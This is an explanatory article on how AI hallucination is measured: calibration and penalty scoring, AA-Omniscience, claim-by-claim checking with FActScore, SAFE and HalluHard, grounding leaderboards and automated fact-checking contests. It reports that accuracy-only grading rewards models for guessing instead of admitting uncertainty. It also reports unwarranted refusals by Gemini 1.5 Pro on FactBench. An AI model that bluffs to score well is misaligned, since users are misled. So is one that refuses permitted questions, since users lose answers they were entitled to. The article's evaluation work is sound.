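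Poor calibration sharply lowers a model's score under a stated confidence threshold. At t = 0.9, this model would answer the 40 questions to which it assigns 95% confidence. It would gain 32 points for the right answers and lose 9 points for each of the 8 wrong ones, for a total of −40, whereas abstaining on every question would score 0.

A low calibration error does not make a model useful, however. If the same model gave its confidence as 73% on all 100 questions, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use that figure to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. It can also be easier for a weaker model to recognize its limits. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to judge whether it can answer correctly.

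Kalai and colleagues suggest another test, which uses a model's behaviour at different confidence thresholds instead of its stated percentages. They call this behavioural calibration. The tester runs the same questions with thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and compares the rates of right and wrong answers. A model that makes as many errors at 0.9 as at 0.5 is not responding to the threshold, whatever its stated confidence. The method avoids comparing the many possible wordings of an answer, but it requires a separate run for each threshold.

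### The lower bound on errors

Calibration is also one of the terms in Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on the errors of a base model. In full, the bound reads:

share of invalid output ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible but invalid ones. The sorting error is the share of statements mislabelled when half come from error-free training data and half are drawn at random from the invalid statements. The sorting rule labels a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/E. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above this cut-off and those statements' share of the training data.

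The proof considers the two possible sorting mistakes separately.

1. Some invalid statements end up above the cut-off. The model gives each of them a probability of more than 1/E, so it produces them at least as often as they turn up in the invalid half of the mix.
2. Some valid statements end up below the cut-off. If they make up 15% of the training data, the model must also give about 15% of its probability to statements below the cut-off, to within δ. The valid ones can account for at most V/E of this, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest of the probability goes to invalid statements.

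The factor of 2 appears because adding the error rates on the two halves gives twice the sorting error. For birthdays, each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 invalid ones, so V/E is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the sorting error is 10% and δ is one percentage point, at least 18% of the output is invalid.

Training keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling that probability down or up would fit the training data better, and training makes such adjustments. Consistent with this, GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but further training with rewards made it less so.

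The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, because the source of the sorting error is known for these facts. The researchers use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a sample, the share of items that occur only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If many people's birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, many other people's birthdays must not appear at all, and the model can only guess those.

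The exact form of this result gives a stronger guarantee with more training data. Suppose the training data include 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. With a probability of at least 99%, a perfectly calibrated model is then wrong at least 18% of the time, close to the 20% share of single mentions. With only 1 million statements and the same 20% share, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7% because the allowance for chance is larger. Models rarely make errors on facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday.

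A model can also fail at sorting because its design leaves out information it needs. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model uses the same input, "out of", to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". On an even mix of the two sentences, it is wrong at least half of the time, however much text it has trained on.

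### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, contrary to some articles they cite from *Nature* and *Scientific American*. They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates if it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. However, people want a chatbot to do much more than that. Other theoretical work they cite shows that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid responses. Abstaining is one way to avoid invalid output by giving up some valid responses.

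Web search reduces hallucinations but doesn't solve the problem. When a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Search is also little help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the field already has tests designed to measure hallucination, and that penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. But they argue that a few such tests have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing. They note that the 2025 AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI, found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain wide adoption.

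The causal claim is the weakest part of their case. Simple arithmetic shows that accuracy rewards guessing, and the audit confirms that accuracy is the usual score, but neither shows how much of the hallucination in current chatbots comes from this incentive. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with penalties for errors and one without, and comparing them. gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini don't provide this comparison because they belong to different generations of models.

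The paper also lists limits of its framework, which treats a biography with one false claim the same as one with twenty. The framework cannot handle questions whose intended meaning is unstated, such as one about "phones" from someone who means landlines. It covers only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", although a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means.

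### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applied a penalty to a large new test. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous, repetitive or too easy. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when a programming language's documentation was last modified.

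The models work without web search. Their instructions say that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't mention a penalty or a threshold. A language model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the reference answer to a question about the energy content of coal coke is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

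The main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. An incorrect answer lowers the score as much as a correct answer raises it, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions.

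When the index launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The table shows four of those models and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released shortly afterwards. The results for Gemini 3 Pro come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The third column of figures and the index values marked "about" are calculated from the first two columns of figures.

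| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, among all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

Of these models, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered the fewest questions correctly, but it had by far the lowest hallucination rate and scored higher than GPT-5 on the index. Gemini 3 Pro had both the highest hallucination rate and the highest index score. It gave fewer wrong answers in total than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly.

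Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have come fourth of the 36, with a score of 0, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point per error instead of a full point. This would raise the scores of models that attempt answers, while a model that always refused would still score 0. They also warn that questions written by GPT-5 may suit OpenAI's models, and that the test is entirely in English, with many sources from English-speaking countries.

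Artificial Analysis replaced this version with v1.1 in October 2026. The company says the new version has 3,000 questions. It dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. A newer grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks the responses. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on v1.1.

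### Current standings and the denominator

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the index the net score. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced about two weeks before Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon led on net score, not on hallucination rate.

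Carbon's 11% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all questions. If x is the share of correct answers, its net score gives x − 0.11 × (1 − x) = 0.54, so x = 58.6%. Of the remaining 41.4%, 11% were wrong answers, or about 4.6% of all questions. The same calculation for Claude Fable 5.1 starts from its accuracy and net score.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
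|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Correct, among all questions | about 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect, among all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Incorrect, among correct and incorrect answers | about 7% | about 24% |
| Incorrect, among responses that were not correct | 11% | about 69% |

A smaller rate is just as easy to misread. Suppose a model has a net score of 54, and a news report gives its hallucination rate as 4.2%, close to Argon's. The model would have answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. Its errors would be 4.2% of the other 44.1%, or 1.9% of all questions, which is less than half of what "wrong 4.2% of the time" suggests. It would have given no answer, or only a partial one, to about 42% of the questions.

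Measured this way, the hallucination rate is at least as high as the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, but it can be lower than the share of its answers that are wrong. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini has a hallucination rate of 33%, but 54% of the answers it gives are wrong, so the lower figure would mislead a user who sees only those answers.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 60, has a rate of 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. If a new version correctly answers 40 of the questions on which the old one abstained, and nothing else changes, the rate doubles to 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* made the related point that Gemini's reported rate of 91%, which had spread online, did not mean the model was inaccurate. The rate measures how often a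 model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer, and the denominator is reasonable for that purpose.

Which model ranks first also depends on the penalty. With the half-point deduction that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Carbon would score about 56 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 57, but the published figures are rounded, so this gap is too small to rank them. With a smaller deduction, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead.

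## Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or a summary of the law can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single verdict of right or wrong is too coarse. Testers split a long answer into claims, check each against evidence and combine the verdicts into a score.

### The procedure on an invented biography

Suppose a model writes this about Ilse Marton, an invented chemist:

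> Ilse Marton was a Hungarian chemist, born in Szeged in 1911. She studied in Vienna and moved to Leeds in 1938. There she discovered a blue dye and married a violinist. She was an inspiring teacher.

The check has six steps, and language models usually carry out most of them.

1. Split the answer into claims. The second sentence contains two, one about Vienna and one about Leeds.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "There she discovered a blue dye" becomes "Ilse Marton discovered a blue dye in Leeds." If the program takes "there" to mean Vienna, it creates an error that the model never made.
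3. Drop what nobody can check. "She was an inspiring teacher" is an opinion.
4. Retrieve evidence. Suppose an encyclopedia entry describes Marton as a Hungarian chemist who was born in Szeged in 1913, studied in Vienna, moved to Leeds in 1938 and discovered a blue dye there. If the search returned an entry on another person of the same name, most of the verdicts would be worthless.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim.
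6. Combine the verdicts.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ilse Marton was Hungarian. | Supported |
| Ilse Marton was a chemist. | Supported |
| Ilse Marton was born in Szeged. | Supported |
| Ilse Marton was born in 1911. | Contradicted |
| Ilse Marton studied in Vienna. | Supported |
| Ilse Marton moved to Leeds in 1938. | Supported |
| Ilse Marton discovered a blue dye in Leeds. | Supported |
| Ilse Marton married a violinist in Leeds. | Undetermined |

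The evidence supports six of the eight claims, or 75%. If the tester leaves out the undetermined claim about the marriage, the score is six of seven, or 86%.

### How finer splitting changes the score

The same biography gets a different score if the program splits it more coarsely or more finely.

| Way of splitting | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 3 | 1 | 33% |
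| The eight claims above | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| One claim per detail | 13 | 9 | 69% |

When each sentence counts as one claim, the first sentence fails because of the wrong birth year and the third fails because of the marriage. In the finest split, the marriage becomes three unsupported claims: that Marton married, that her husband was a violinist and that the wedding was in Leeds. The move to Leeds becomes two supported claims and the dye becomes three. Finer splitting therefore gives more weight to the most detailed statements, and can raise or lower the score.

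Padding raises the score too. If the model added four obvious facts, such as that Szeged is in Hungary, the evidence would support 10 of 12 claims instead of 6 of 8, and the score would rise to 83% with both problems still in the text. Scores from two tests are comparable only if both use the same splitting program and instructions.

Testers can also measure the share of answers that contain any error, which gives a much higher rate. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error. OpenAI has published both kinds of figure in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. According to the news site Aigazine, about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 7.3% of its responses had at least one major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 0.8% and 5.8%.

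### FActScore and short answers

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this procedure a common way to test models. The researchers asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The score of one answer is:

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over the answers it gives, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58% when people did the checking. An automated version came within two percentage points of the human result, but the averages can be close even if it misjudges many individual claims, because accepting a false claim offsets rejecting a true one.

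FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that the evidence supports. A model can raise its score by writing less. A biography that said only "Ilse Marton was a chemist" would score 100% but tell the reader almost nothing.

### SAFE, LongFact and F1 at K

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, added a measure of how much an answer contains. It introduced LongFact, 2,280 prompts that ask for long answers on 38 topics, and SAFE, a program that checks the answers with Google searches. The score, F1 at K, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number the tester thinks a reader wants, up to a maximum of 1.

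precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table applies the formula to the one-sentence answer, the biography and two longer invented answers. The value 64 is one of two the researchers used.

| Answer | Precision | F1 at 10 | F1 at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
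| 1 supported claim, 0 unsupported | 100% | 18% | 3% |
| 6 supported, 2 unsupported | 75% | 67% | 17% |
| 10 supported, 0 unsupported | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| 24 supported, 8 unsupported | 75% | 86% | 50% |

The one-sentence answer no longer scores highest, but the ranking of the last two answers depends on K. A reader who wants ten facts should prefer the answer without errors, while at K = 64 the longer answer scores almost twice as high despite its eight unsupported claims. Recall at K also counts facts regardless of their importance, so an answer about Marton could score well without mentioning the dye.

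SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The raters had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web, which may explain some of the disagreements.

### Why testers needed harder tests

SAFE makes up to five searches for each claim and reads the short snippets in the search results, not the pages themselves. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE may therefore reject a true claim when its support lies in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. This limitation matters mainly for technical claims, rather than for facts that any encyclopedia contains.

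The older prompts have also become easy. In OpenAI's chart for seven models without web browsing, the lowest hallucination rate on one half of LongFact was 0.8%. Rates on the FActScore prompts still varied widely, from 3.7% to 37.7%. When OpenAI turned browsing on for five of the seven models, their FActScore rates were between 1.0% and 5.7%.

One response was to collect harder prompts from real use. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 such prompts on 150 topics, chosen because they often led models into factual errors. Its checking method, VERIFY, searches the web and labels content as supported, unsupported or undecidable. VERIFY's judgments correlated more strongly with human ones than those of earlier methods. Llama 3.1 405B did no better on these prompts than the 70B version. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused notably often, and in 25% of cases the refusal was unwarranted,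 so its precision has to be considered together with its refusal rate.

### HalluHard's questions and citations

HalluHard, published in February 2026, tests conversations instead of single answers and requires models to cite their sources. It has 950 opening questions:

- 250 legal questions. Most come from an existing verified set, and a language model wrote 50 from past California bar exams. One asks whether a witness may testify that the defendant had announced a trip to his mother's the night before the alleged crime.
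- 250 research questions based on the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half concern papers with 5 to 30 citations and half concern papers with more than 1,000.
- 250 medical questions based on official guidelines that were public before 2023.
- 200 programming questions in Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

After each answer, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, for three rounds in all. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

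For law, research and medicine, a program extracts claims that come with a citation and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. A sample conversation on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* includes the claim that SimpleQA gathers challenging questions on diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but SimpleQA accepts only questions whose answers do not change, so the claim fails the second check. The claim also illustrates the splitting problem, because two of its three descriptions of SimpleQA are right. A program that split it into three claims would have counted one hallucination in three claims instead of one hallucination in a single claim.

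To check a claim, the program searches up to five times, stopping when a language model rates the evidence as sufficient. Unlike SAFE, it opens the pages and PDF files, then selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text for the judging model. If that model cannot reach a verdict, another model with web search checks the claim.

Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a judge with web search checks each response as a whole for invented packages, imports and functions. A response with even one such error counts as a hallucination.

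Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates independently check more than 120 claims in ten research answers. The work took about ten hours because they had to read the papers. The two agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. HalluHard's program matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, and SAFE matched it 81.8% of the time. That gap is only about seven claims, all from one of the four fields, so it is modest evidence that reading full texts helps.

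### Results with and without web search

To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and sampled up to five claims per response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and field. They used all 200 programming questions. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for some of the configurations they tested.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
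|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

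Web search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The improvement was largest in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse in law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In the research questions, search mostly solved the problem of invented sources. It was less successful at making models report their sources correctly.

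| Model | Source missing or wrongly cited | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the full text, often in a PDF that the models could not open from a search link. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which probably explains part of the gap between them. A model can therefore lower its rate by citing sources that are easier to read.

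These percentages are better suited to comparing models under the same conditions than to estimating how often a user will read something false in ordinary chatbot answers. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, while false claims without a citation aren't counted. Without search, the models had to produce exact references from memory, which few users ask of them. The average also combines a share of claims in three fields with a share of whole responses in the fourth. The comparison of models with search is incomplete, because the program could not open the links that Gemini returned, and the researchers did not test the open-weight models (models anyone can download) with search.

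### Later turns, reasoning effort and obscure facts

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first answer appeared again later, and Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their earlier mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. Tests that use only single questions can't measure either change.

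Letting a model reason before it answers usually lowered its hallucination rate, but more reasoning did not reliably lower it further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. However, its answers in the sample contained 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high, so the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to about 651 even though the rate fell slightly.

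A published rate should therefore come with the effort setting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra carried a disclaimer that scores were the maximum at any effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card does not always explain the tests properly. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the launch post first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% the same day and later restored 4.2%.

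In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about artworks from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, then asked the same questions about invented artworks and papers. Models declined less often and hallucinated more when the item was real but obscure than when it was invented. The researchers suspect that a few traces in the training data are enough to make a model guess. If so, a good score on invented names, as in HalluLens, does not show that a model will decline to answer when it lacks the facts about something real but obscure.

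### Answers that must stay within a document

Many products give the model a document and ask it to use nothing else. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first searches a collection, such as a company's manuals, and passes the relevant texts to the model with the user's question. Testers of these products already have the evidence, so they can skip the web search and judge only faithfulness, which is whether the supplied text supports the answer.

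An entailment classifier estimates whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. It is a language model, usually a small one that takes little compute to run, trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Some versions give a single score for support, and the tester chooses the cut-off.

Many classifiers can process only a few pages at a time, so they can miss support that is spread across a long document. Suppose page 3 of a report gives a company's 2023 revenue as €40 million, and page 90 gives its 2024 revenue as €50 million. A summary correctly says that revenue rose by a quarter. A classifier that checks one page at a time finds no support for this claim on either page. A classifier given both pages together has the figures it needs, but it must still calculate the increase.

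Researchers can train and test such classifiers on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses from six language models. The models summarised articles, answered questions from retrieved passages and turned structured data into prose. Annotators marked the exact words that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. These hallucinations arose naturally, unlike the deliberately false answers in HaluEval.

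### FACTS Grounding

Google's 2024 FACTS Grounding test uses LLM judges instead of a small classifier. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request and an instruction to rely on the document alone. The judges first reject answers that don't adequately address the request, so a model cannot score well with safe but useless answers. They then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. The first version averaged the verdicts of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, because a judge may favour answers from models in its own family.

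In 2025, Google included an updated version as one of the four parts of the FACTS Leaderboard. The launch scores below come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

| Part of the test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| From memory | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| With web search | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
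| Images | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, at 68.8%. An answer can lose credit for declining a question or failing to address the request, as well as for factual errors, so this score doesn't necessarily mean that the model gets facts wrong about a third of the time, as Hacks/Hackers takes it to. The part with search and the part from memory use different questions, so the table doesn't measure the effect of web search. HalluHard's comparison is better for that because it gives the same model the same opening questions with and without search.

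### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for RAG, has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It asks each model to summarise a set of articles in no more than 20% of their length, using only the information in them. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

The leading models' scores on the original leaderboard eventually became very close, so Vectara launched a harder version in late 2025. It uses 7,731 articles, up from 1,000, with lengths of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a manual on the start-up settings of a computer chip. Using more articles also reduces the effect of chance. At a hallucination rate of 3.3%, the standard error falls from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.2.

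Hallucination rates were much higher than on the old version. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Longer and more complex articles led to more hallucinations. HalluHard, by contrast, found that more capable models generally hallucinated less, so a model's rank on HalluHard is a poor guide to how well it keeps to a supplied text.

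Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles, but refusing even 5% can lower a model's rate noticeably. Suppose a model refuses 387 of the 7,731 articles and hallucinates in about 242 (3.3%) of its 7,344 summaries. If it had also summarised the articles it refused and hallucinated on half of them, its rate would have been 5.6%.

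The more serious doubt is that HHEM, which Vectara sells along with a tool that corrects hallucinations, could rank models in the wrong order if its false alarms depend on their style. Suppose it catches 80% of the hallucinated summaries from each of two models. The first hallucinates in 2% of its summaries but paraphrases freely, and HHEM wrongly flags 4% of its faithful ones. The second hallucinates in 4% but stays close to the original wording, and HHEM wrongly flags only 1% of its faithful ones. The leaderboard would show a rate of 5.5% for the first model and 4.2% for the second, even though the first hallucinates less often.

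Vectara's researchers acknowledge that automatic detection has limits. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes a second method developed to address those limits, in which an LLM judge sees examples that people have annotated. The work is useful, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same company. Outsiders cannot rerun the leaderboard because Vectara keeps the articles private, though this also makes it harder for models to train on them. A company choosing a model can run its own check by having people label a few hundred summaries of its own documents, without seeing which model wrote each one, and comparing the labels with HHEM's scores.

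## Detecting misinformation automatically

Checking a model's long answer claim by claim resembles the work of journalists who fact-check politicians, news reports and social media posts. Programs can do parts of this work. They first have to find the statements worth checking, and they often have to judge a new claim before much reliable evidence about it exists.

### One claim from speech to verdict

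On 2 November 2020, the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the USA had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this claim as an example. The steps below follow the order in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes an annual competition where research teams run their programs on the same fact-checking data.

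A classifier first estimates whether each sentence of a speech is worth fact-checking. It should keep Griffith's sentence and drop greetings, jokes and opinions. Researchers often train such classifiers on ClaimBuster, a set of 23,533 hand-labelled statements from US presidential debates. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) uses the 2016 debates for testing, in which 725 of 2,740 statements (26%) were worth checking.

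The program then looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, since people repeat false claims in new words long after someone has refuted them. Finding a match saves work, but the earlier fact-check can be out of date. For example, a fact-check of US emissions written in 2017 would not cover 2018.

If nobody has checked the claim, the program turns it into questions and searches for answers. In the example, total US emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, and carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

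The program next picks one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The human annotators chose the last of these for Griffith's claim. A possible justification is that emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017 but the claim leaves out the later rise.

### FEVER and AVeriTeC

FEVER, a dataset from 2018, made this task popular among researchers. Its claims were written for the dataset, and Wikipedia was the only source of evidence, so a good score was weak evidence that a system could check real political claims. AVeriTeC uses claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already checked. It began with 4,568 claims, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues added 1,215 for a competition in 2024.

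One annotator takes the main claim from a published fact-check and rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. A second writes questions, answers them from the article and the web, and gives a verdict. A third sees only the questions and answers and gives another verdict. If the verdicts differ, two more people repeat the last two steps, and the researchers discard the claim if those two also disagree. All the evidence must have been online before the claim was made.

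About two thirds of the claims are false, so a program could reach high accuracy by answering "refuted" every time. To prevent this, a correct verdict earns credit only if the program also finds adequate evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, in which an LLM judge split the annotators' evidence into single facts and counted how many the program's evidence covered. The program's evidence had to cover more than half of them.

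Suppose the judge finds four facts in the evidence on Griffith's claim: the 2007 total, the 2017 total, the three years of decline and the rise in 2018.

| Facts the program found | Share | Program's verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both totals | 2 of 4 | Cherry-picking | 0 |
| Both totals and the 2018 rise | 3 of 4 | Supported | 0 |
| Both totals and the 2018 rise | 3 of 4 | Cherry-picking | 1 |

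### Why the best scores are not comparable

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third competition, on claims that combine text with a picture. The baseline in this table is a simple system that the organisers supply.

| Competition | Test claims | Evidence needed for credit | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
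| AVeriTeC 2024 | 2,214 | Word-overlap score of at least 0.25 | 63% | 11% |
| AVeriTeC 2025 | 1,000 | More than half of the reference facts | 33% | 20% |
| AVerImaTeC 2026 | 352 | At least 30% of the reference evidence | 55% | 11% |

The rules and the evidence test both changed in 2025, so the fall from 63% to 33% does not mean that the programs got worse. In 2025, they had to run on a single graphics processor, use only open-weight models and spend no more than a minute per claim on average. The 2024 evidence test compared wording, and its scores had almost no correlation (0.005) with human ratings of how well the evidence covered the reference. One program's evidence gave different numbers from the reference but still scored highly because the sentences were alike. The LLM judge's scores had a better but still modest correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings.

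*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by that year's winning team, reports very different rankings when the same answers are scored under the old and new evidence tests. Under the old test, the organisers' baseline came first with 0.50 and the eventual winner scored 0.41. Under the new test, the winner scored 0.33 and the baseline scored 0.20, joint last of the seven systems listed.

The 2024 result has another flaw. To spare teams the cost of a search engine, the organisers gave them about 955 web documents per claim. For some claims, these included human fact-checkers' articles that already gave the verdict. The organisers later removed these articles, but the 63% was achieved with the original collection and is probably too high.

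### Numbers and full articles in CheckThat! 2026

One of the CheckThat! tasks for 2026 deals with claims about numbers and dates, a known weakness of fact-checking programs. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, programs averaged 0.16 on numerical claims and 0.30 on claims about events or properties.

Another task, new in 2026, is to write a full fact-checking article. According to CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3*, the program receives the claim, the verdict and the evidence documents, so the task tests writing rather than the ability to work out whether a claim is true. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper by one of the teams, cites earlier human evaluations in which articles drafted by language models were still worse than those written by experts. The organisers withheld the human-written articles for the test claims, so teams could not calculate the part of their score that depends on them until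 the competition ended. This made interim scores an incomplete guide to the final ranking.

### When a language model does the checking

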